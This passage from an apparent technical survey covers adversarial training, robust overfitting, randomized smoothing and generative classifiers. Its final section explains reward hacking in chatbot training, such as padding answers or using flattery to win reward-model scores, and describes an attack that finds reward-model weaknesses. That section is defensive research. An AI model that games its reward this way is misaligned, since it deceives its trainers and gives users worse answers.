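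The conjecture was somewhat optimistic. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training classified 51.8% of pictures correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 46.7% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of stronger attacks. That gap is small compared with the improvement over standard training, which leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy at this budget.

### Why fragile features lose their weight

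The effect on features is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier that gives each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ. Its margin is y·Σwᵢxᵢ. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε does most damage by moving each one against the label, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε for every unit of weight, positive or negative. The average margin under attack is therefore

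Σ(wᵢ·μᵢ − ε·|wᵢ|), where μᵢ = E[y·xᵢ]

A feature with a positive mean μᵢ raises this total only if μᵢ is greater than ε.

In the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the strong feature has a mean of 0.9 and each weak feature has a mean of 0.03. With ε = 0.06, a unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 to the average margin, while a unit on a weak feature subtracts 0.03. A weight of −1 on a weak feature would subtract 0.09, so the best weight for it is zero. Putting a unit of weight on every weak feature would add 300 to the average margin without an attacker, but subtract 300 with one.

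The average margin is only a rough guide because the losses used in practice also depend on how much the margin varies between examples. With the hinge loss, for example, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight once ε is at least twice their mean. They saw a similar cut-off when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, but adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

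A deep network has no fixed list of inputs to keep or drop, and it can also learn to compute a feature in a way that is harder to disturb. But a pattern that the attack can reverse still raises the training loss, so the weight updates reduce the network's reliance on it.

### Choosing the norm and the budget

The norm affects which features the classifier uses. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε·√(Σwᵢ²). If other features already have weight, giving a weak feature a very small weight barely changes this square root, so every feature with a positive mean still gets some weight. Only the ℓ∞ attack applies the cut-off to each feature separately. Judging by the linear model, ℓ∞ is therefore the more natural choice for removing faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels.

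For an ℓ2 attack, each PGD step moves the picture a fixed distance along the gradient instead of using only its signs, and Π shortens the total change if it exceeds the budget. Wang, Ye and colleagues used a budget of 128/255, about 0.5, with steps of 32/255.

Tsipras and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and tested each network at the budget it was trained for.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
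|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.4% | 68.7% |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 75.8% | 39.8% |

Each network faced a different attack, so the last column can't be used to rank them. Clean accuracy is comparable across the networks, and it falls faster as the budget grows. It drops 5.7 points from no attack to 4/255, and another 6.9 from 4/255 to 8/255.

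If the aim is to defend a system, the budget should be based on what an attacker could do. If the aim is to stop a network from using a particular faint pattern, it is better to start from the pattern's strength and use the smallest budget that works. In Tao and colleagues' experiments with planted noise, budgets below the pattern's strength often worked better than budgets that matched it, so lower budgets are worth trying first. Mouton and colleagues chose 4/255 for medical images, half the usual value for CIFAR-10.

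Training on a mixture of altered and unmodified pictures also recovers some clean accuracy. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, a half-and-half mixture raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy by almost as much, from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### Plain adversarial loss or TRADES

A more popular way to control this exchange is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

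robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but would classify differently after some change within the budget. One of their networks had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%. Its robust error of 43.4% was therefore the sum of a clean error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

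L(f(x), y) + β·max over δ in Δ(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified picture. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p(x + δ)) over the classes. It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy on unmodified pictures. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.

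Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the worst allowed change moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is −log 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and about a third comes from the clean picture. With β = 6 the total is 1.46, and over 90% comes from the difference between the two predictions. Plain adversarial training would use only the altered picture and its label, so its loss would be −log 0.6 = 0.51.

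TRADES also uses a different attack, which looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, without using the label. At the unmodified picture, the divergence between the two predictions is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so PGD would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise first.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and several values of β, then attacked each trained model with 20 steps of PGD.

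| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the task.

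In the original comparison on a larger network, TRADES with β = 6 reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for plain adversarial training. Most of that advantage disappeared when Wang, Ye and colleagues trained networks with both methods under the same conditions, kept the best weights from each run, and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Network | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
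|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, β = 6 | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Plain | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 85.4% | 51.9% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES now gains about one point of robust accuracy and loses two or three points of clean accuracy. Its advantage probably looked larger in the past because the older figures for plain adversarial training came from networks that had trained for too long, a problem discussed below. The better argument for TRADES today is that an engineer can set the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by changing one number, and that its second term needs no labels. Plain adversarial training is simpler and a sensible default where clean accuracy matters more.

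TRADES keeps the predictions for the clean and altered pictures close together even when the clean prediction is wrong, which is a known weakness. A later method, MART, multiplies the divergence by one minus the probability of the correct class, so the divergence counts most for pictures the network gets wrong. It also uses the altered picture in the first term of the loss. In the same tests on ResNet-18, MART had higher robust accuracy than TRADES under ten-step PGD (53.6% against 52.1%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (46.7% against 47.6%). Someone who compared the two losses by PGD accuracy alone would probably choose the wrong one.

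The medical study by Mouton and colleagues provides an example of a complete recipe. They used TRADES with β = 5, a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps, and tuned the other training settings separately for each dataset. They softened the labels slightly, averaged the weights over recent updates, and used accuracy on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. Under AutoAttack, the networks scored between 57% and 74%, depending on the dataset, while networks trained without adversarial training scored close to zero.

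### Attack steps, model size and extra data

The computation an attack needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its strength does not. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a few steps, and trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven. The network correctly classified 50.0% of test pictures under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one, so the attack used in training was only slightly weaker than the best available. Seven to ten steps has remained the usual range.

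Larger networks help more than longer attacks do. A classifier that only has to separate the training pictures can use a fairly simple boundary, but a robust one has to separate the whole boxes of allowed changes around those pictures, which requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every picture to the same class, although they could learn the task well with standard training. In the table above, moving from ResNet-18 to the much wider WideResNet-28-10 raised both clean and robust accuracy by more than four points with plain adversarial training. Few other changes improve both by that much, but the larger network is slower to train and run.

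Extra data also tends to improve both. The obvious source is more real pictures, which don't need human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues show how to add them to TRADES. A network trained the standard way labels the new pictures, and the robust network then learns from the original and new pictures, with one number setting how much the new ones count. This works only if there are enough new pictures that resemble the original ones.

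Generated pictures remove that limit. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model to produce the additional training pictures and reached a robust accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.6 points above the previous best. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated pictures. They used the results to divide their computing budget better and reached about 74%. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, so they expect that scale alone will not make a network fully robust at 8/255.

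These figures are more than 20 points above those for a ResNet-18 trained on the original 50,000 pictures, but reaching them also takes much more computation. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, point out that training on generated pictures helps but requires far more data and computation, and suggest choosing those pictures more carefully instead of making more.

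### Robust overfitting

Training for a long time rarely does much harm in standard training, but it does in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point, the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while the loss on attacked test pictures rises. Researchers usually call this robust overfitting, and it often begins just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate.

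In a typical run by Wei and colleagues, a network similar to ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. Its robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 47.8% after pass 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end. An engineer who watches only the training loss will miss this drop. Catching it requires attacking a set of held-out pictures after every pass and keeping the weights that do best. These pictures should be separate from the final test set, since choosing weights on the test set inflates the result. Rice and colleagues report that keeping earlier weights this way cut the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4% with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. This alone brought plain adversarial training level with the best methods of the time.

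Part of the explanation is memorisation, since a network can learn to resist attacks on its training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Wei and colleagues propose a more specific explanation. They distinguish features that belong to one class from cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck", so a network that uses them gives some probability to "truck" when it sees a car. Early in training, this adds little to the loss compared with how much wheels reduce it by ruling out birds and frogs. Later, when the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on something found only on cars, such as the shape of the roof.

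To measure this, they multiply each number in the network's penultimate layer by its weight for the correct class to get each feature's contribution to the answer. They average these contributions over the attacked test pictures of each class, compute the cosine similarity for every pair of classes, and add up the positive values. A high total means the network relies on the same features for different classes.

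| Training budget | Total after pass 10 | Total at the peak | Total at the end | Robust accuracy, peak to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% to 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% to 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% to 28.1% |

The total rises until robust accuracy peaks and then falls by half or more. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on two other datasets, with ℓ2 attacks and in a vision transformer. They found hardly any change at a budget of 2/255, where there is also little robust overfitting. They argue that very large budgets reduce the overfitting because the network never learns many shared features. The accuracies don't support that very well, because the drop shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2 but is 10% to 12% of the peak in all three rows.

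A small model shows why the loss might discard features that the network needs. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss compares the score of the correct class with that of its strongest rival, and the attacker can weaken the first and strengthen the second at the same time. A unit of weight on a class's own feature therefore gains

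μ − 2ε

while a unit on the shared features gains

μ − σ/√π − 2ε

The additional σ/√π appears because each rival class lacks one of the two shared features that the correct class has, and the strongest rival is the one whose missing feature is weaker in that picture. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the class's own features keep their weight up to a budget of 0.5, but the shared features keep theirs only up to 0.36. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight of the class's own features, always makes the model more likely to answer correctly under attack.

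The model explains why a larger budget removes shared features, but not why the network drops them halfway through training. The evidence for why that happens is a correlation between the similarity total and robust accuracy, and memorisation could lower both. The results with soft labels fit the explanation better. A soft label might give a picture 85% "automobile" and 10% "truck", so the network isn't penalised for responding to wheels. When Wei and colleagues took soft labels from another trained network, the similarity total and robust accuracy were about the same at the end of training as when robust accuracy peaked. They cite an earlier result in which soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Soft labels are worth trying when robust accuracy falls late in training, even if they work for a different reason.

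### Sudden collapse with one-step attacks

The obvious way to save time is to take a single large step instead of ten small ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Training then needs two gradient computations per batch instead of 11. A related method, called "free" adversarial training, saves even more computation. *SORA* (2026) describes it as using the same gradient computation to alter the pictures and update the weights, so the attack adds almost no extra computation.

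One-step training can work well for a while and then fail within a few hundred updates. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on its training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in which this happened around the 13th pass through the data. Accuracy under the one-step attack jumped at the same time, so the network seemed to be improving sharply by the measure used in training.

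The network has learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. One large step works reliably only if the slope of the loss at the picture holds all the way to the edge of the budget. A network can learn a loss that rises near the picture and then falls again, so the large step overshoots the peak and produces a harmless change. PGD takes small steps and finds the peak. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that networks trained with one-step attacks at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets the loss is often close to a straight line, and then one step finds nearly the same changes as PGD.

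*Fast is better than free* found that one-step training can produce a robust network if the attack starts from a random point within the budget and the step isn't too large. The random start makes it harder for the network to adapt to one fixed altered picture, but training can still collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several other remedies. GradAlign adds a term to the loss that keeps the gradients at the clean and altered pictures similar. N-FGSM uses stronger changes and leaves out the step that pulls them back inside the budget. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from information saved on earlier passes.

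With any of these methods, running PGD on one small batch of training pictures after every pass, or more often, is a useful precaution that takes little computation. If accuracy on that batch collapses, the last weights saved before the drop can be restored. *Fast is better than free* reports that this rescues failed runs to some degree. One-step training is a reasonable way to compare settings quickly, but PGD is worth the extra computation for the final network because it is considerably safer.

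### A budget that changes the true class

Adversarial training assumes that the label stays correct after any allowed change, which is false when the budget is large enough. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues use this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, for which the network was tested only with FGSM.

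In a simple example of such a case from Zhang and colleagues, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes in blocks of width ε. A classifier that has learned the blocks is always right on clean inputs but always wrong under attack, since the other class is never more than ε away. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Adversarial training therefore favors the second classifier, even though it ignores the input.

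On photographs, problems start at budgets well below 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at most 0.212 in any colour value, so a budget of 0.106, or 27/255, can turn both into the same picture. Tsipras and colleagues used a budget of 0.125 to produce visible changes in CIFAR-10 pictures, and say that training against changes this large would be impossible because they can alter the true class. Even at the usual 8/255, a few labels may become wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels.

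If the budget is too large, the loss on attacked training pictures hardly falls, and the network gives nearly the same probabilities for every picture. With ten equally common classes, the loss stays near log 10, or about 2.3. A network that is too small for its task behaves the same way, so it makes sense to try a wider one before lowering the budget. Looking at a few dozen altered pictures is a more direct check. If a person hesitates over their labels, the network is being trained on wrong labels.

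### Changes to the procedure since 2025

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the schedule. They trained with unmodified pictures for the first 20 of 100 passes and used adversarial training for the rest. Ten-step PGD makes an adversarial pass take 11 times as much computation as a standard one, so this should save about 18% of the computation, and they measured roughly 17%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%. Using standard training for 10% to 30% of the passes worked about equally well. At 50%, robust accuracy in their tests fell from 40.1% to 36.8%.

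Their baseline is weak, however. Wang, Ye and colleagues got 46.7% from plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 at the same budget, ten points more. The schedule might therefore be correcting for poor settings elsewhere. It is easy enough to be worth trying anyway, but it is unlikely to add three points to a well-tuned recipe.

*Robust Alignment* starts from a disagreement about boundary examples, pictures that the network only just classifies correctly. Some earlier methods gave them more weight in training, while others gave them less or weakened the attack on them. Wang, Ye and colleagues defined them as pictures that an attack of size 0.8/255, a tenth of the full budget, can already flip. They then trained networks with either that weak attack or no attack on these pictures, and robust accuracy hardly changed. When they instead weakened the attack on all the other correctly classified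 pictures, much of the robustness disappeared.

Their method makes two changes to plain adversarial training as a result. Boundary examples receive only a tenth of the usual budget. The loss also gains a term that compares two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each picture, x₁ and x₂. The software attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′, blends the results in a random proportion m, and penalises the network unless

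f(m·x₁′ + (1 − m)·x₂′) ≈ m·f(x₁) + (1 − m)·f(x₂)

where f gives the class probabilities. The prediction for a blend of altered pictures should match the same blend of the clean predictions. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to give one fixed answer everywhere within the budget. The new term lets the probabilities change gradually, so long as the final label stays the same.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. The researchers also added their changes to ReBAT, a strong recent method that averages weights during training. This raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 82.8% and its robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

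New losses rarely improve both clean and robust accuracy. This one did in most of the comparisons, though the gains are modest. An older method, Cons-AT, also used two versions of each picture and required similar predictions for both after an attack. It scored 83.4% and 47.7% in the same tests, and the difference from the new method is about the same as the spread between repeated runs. The extra attacks also make each update take more computation, which Wang, Ye and colleagues name as a problem still to be solved. A wider network gave a larger improvement for the same effort. Plain adversarial training of the WideResNet-28-10 beat the new method on ResNet-18 by about four points in clean accuracy and three in robust accuracy.

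## Other ways to make a network ignore fragile patterns

PGD adversarial training takes several times the computation of standard training and protects only against small changes within a chosen budget. Someone who already knows that a cue, such as texture in a picture or length in a written answer, is unreliable can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Other methods add noise to the input and take a vote among the predictions, or change what the classifier has to learn. Robustified datasets and sharpness-aware minimization both leave a network with almost no robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, so neither can replace adversarial training.

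### Repainting the training pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Because the choice is random, the new texture doesn't predict the label.

To check that the method removes local texture, they used a network that processes only windows of 9 × 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of pictures. When they trained and tested it on stylised pictures, it scored 10.0%, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

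Training on stylised pictures alone raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds gave 74.6% accuracy, and a final round on ordinary pictures raised this to 76.7%. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of simulated damage such as noise, blur, frost and compression, training on the mixture lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15. The network trained only on stylised pictures did worse than a standard one on blurred pictures, possibly because paintings contain many sharp edges.

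The change in what the network relies on may not last. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that fine-tuning the stylised-only network on ordinary ImageNet pictures gave it a texture bias of 79.7%, about the same as a standard ResNet-50's. The cue-conflict test is therefore worth repeating after fine-tuning a stylised network.

### Robustness without shape bias

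Geirhos and colleagues thought their networks resisted damage because they relied on shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this with edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings with no texture. They used the ResNet-18 network design and 20 ImageNet classes. They trained most of the networks first on altered pictures and then on a mixture of altered pictures and photographs. All of the networks scored about 87% on ordinary pictures. The table shows how many of 100 conflict pictures each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy on the 15 kinds of damage.

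| Training pictures | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The edge-map network followed shape four times as often as the standard one but did slightly worse on damaged pictures. The most robust network followed shape in only 22 pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising acts as strong data augmentation (random changes to training pictures that leave the label correct) and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

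The comparison is not quite even, because in the second stage of training edge maps had a hundredth of the weight of photographs, while stylised photographs had full weight. But stylised edge maps had the same low weight as plain ones and still gave 71.8%, so the weighting can't explain the whole difference.

The same researchers also froze a standard network except for its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the network's internal numbers, and trained those layers on one kind of image damage at a time. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred pictures and from 61.3% to 82.7% on pictures with speckle noise. As with last-layer retraining, the network already had useful features but gave them too little weight. This repair takes little computation, but it requires knowing what damage to expect.

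### Noise, blur and mixed distortions

The simplest augmentation adds random noise or blur to each training picture and keeps its label. This makes detail that the distortion destroys less useful to the network. The network usually gets better at handling that distortion, but Geirhos and colleagues note that training on one distortion generally doesn't make a network robust to others. Frequency tests by Yin and colleagues may partly explain why: training with random noise increased errors at the lowest frequencies, so it would prepare a network poorly for fog.

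Training on varied changes carries over better to new kinds of damage. The stylised networks were not trained on any of the damage in ImageNet-C, yet they improved on most of it. Popular methods such as AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted versions of a picture, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, also rely on variety. Mummadi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such methods make networks learn different features or only improve the ones they would have learned anyway.

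Random noise does little to hide a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. A pattern that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Suppose a network detects it by multiplying the picture by the pattern, value by value, and adding up the results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value looks heavy to a person, but it mostly cancels in this sum, and the pattern still shifts the sum by about seven standard deviations (1.74/0.25). This fits the results of Tao and colleagues, where random noise did little against planted class patterns.

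### Randomized smoothing

Engineers who train with noise can also use it to obtain a guarantee of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer.

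Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the second most common with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.05 for 0.98. If there are only two classes, or if we cautiously give all the remaining probability to the second class, the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.98, R = 0.25 × 2.05 ≈ 0.51, which is just above the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

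The proof works because changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the original answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.25 moves the cloud by one standard deviation and leaves the original answer with at least 85% of the votes. At a length of 0.51, that minimum falls to 50%, and the answer could change. The proof assumes nothing about the design of f, so it applies to networks of any size.

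Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true value is lower.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the answer and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

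Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

An ordinary network does badly on such noisy pictures, so f has to be trained with the same noise. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed network classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

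| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the length of a faint pattern spread over a whole picture. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each value by a third of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes of length up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantee also covers only ℓ2 changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that give guarantees for regions of different shapes, and several negative results about the method's limits.

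Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Classifying a picture without certifying a radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures.

Later versions clean the noisy copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) says that with a very good denoiser, an off-the-shelf classifier should be about as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones, so it needs no special training. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) says that diffusion models have given the best results as denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results on handwritten digits with σ = 0.25. At radius 0.75, guaranteed accuracy was 69.0% for plain smoothing and 90.2% with a pretrained diffusion denoiser. The best method that trained its classifier specially for smoothing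 did better, at 96.9%.

### Generative classifiers

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of each label given the picture, and a single shortcut may be enough for that. A generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of the picture given each label, written p(x|y). It then chooses the class with the highest

p(x|y)·p(y)

where p(y) is how common the class is. To model the whole picture, the network has to learn the bird as well as the water behind it.

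In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classify pictures with diffusion models. They add noise to a test picture and have the model remove it, once as if the picture showed a land bird and once as if it showed a water bird. They repeat this with different noise and choose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they train a language model with a class marker at the start of every example, then choose the marker that makes the test text most probable.

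The table compares this method with standard training. The "hard" columns show accuracy where the shortcut fails or the data come from a new place. All the networks started from random weights, and the researchers chose settings without using the hard cases.

| Task | Standard, ordinary | Standard, hard | Generative, ordinary | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
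| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did 8 to 47 points better on all five hard tests, but the size of the advantage depends on what they are compared with. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on balanced classes scored 68.9%, almost as high as the generative classifier's 69.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues scored higher on both Waterbirds and CelebA by retraining the last layer, but they used pretrained weights and examples where the shortcut fails. Generative classifiers make the most sense when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

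Generative classifiers probably do better because they avoid gradient starvation. In the toxic-comment task, the ordinary classifier's gradient soon fell close to zero on examples where the shortcut worked. The generative model's gradient rose slightly during training, because the model could always make the text a little more probable. When Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained an ordinary classifier to predict text, its worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 35.4% compared with 35.7% without that training. A generative classifier of the same size and design scored 61.4%. Larger ordinary image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds either.

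A simple model with two classes shows when the method fails. A reliable feature is centred on +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a second feature, the shortcut, is right 90% of the time. A linear generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, whereas an ordinary linear classifier used it until it had seen thousands. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the reliable feature to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both standard and hard tests. The generative classifier favours the features that vary least within a class, so it would probably rely on a faint watermark that appeared in every training picture of one class.

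The largest loss on ordinary data was almost 11 points, on toxic comments. The researchers also call the computation needed to classify pictures "impractically high", because the diffusion model has to process many noisy copies of each picture for every possible class. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) combines diffusion classifiers with randomized smoothing to obtain a guaranteed radius, which adds another round of sampling.

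### Reward models that prefer the wrong answers

Language systems have shortcuts too. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs in which people have marked one answer as better, by minimising

−log s(R(x, better) − R(x, worse))

where x is the question, R is the score, and s turns the difference between scores into a probability. The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may score length itself, and the chatbot will learn to pad its answers. Developers call this reward hacking. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists flattery and demographic cues among the other patterns that mislead reward models.

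If developers know the cue, they can change the data. A method called RRM adds pairs that compare an answer to the question with a random answer to another question. The off-topic answer may be just as long and polished, so these qualities no longer predict which answer is better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model to separate features that affect quality from those that don't. In tests on answers with flattering phrases, the model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 on new ones.

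Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for unknown cues automatically:

1. Take the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second one, R₂, trained differently.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores very low. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12.
3. Keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on normal answers.
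4. Pair each one with a good normal answer, mark the normal answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data.
5. Train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

This attack found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed in 79% to 100% of cases that the attack answers were worse.

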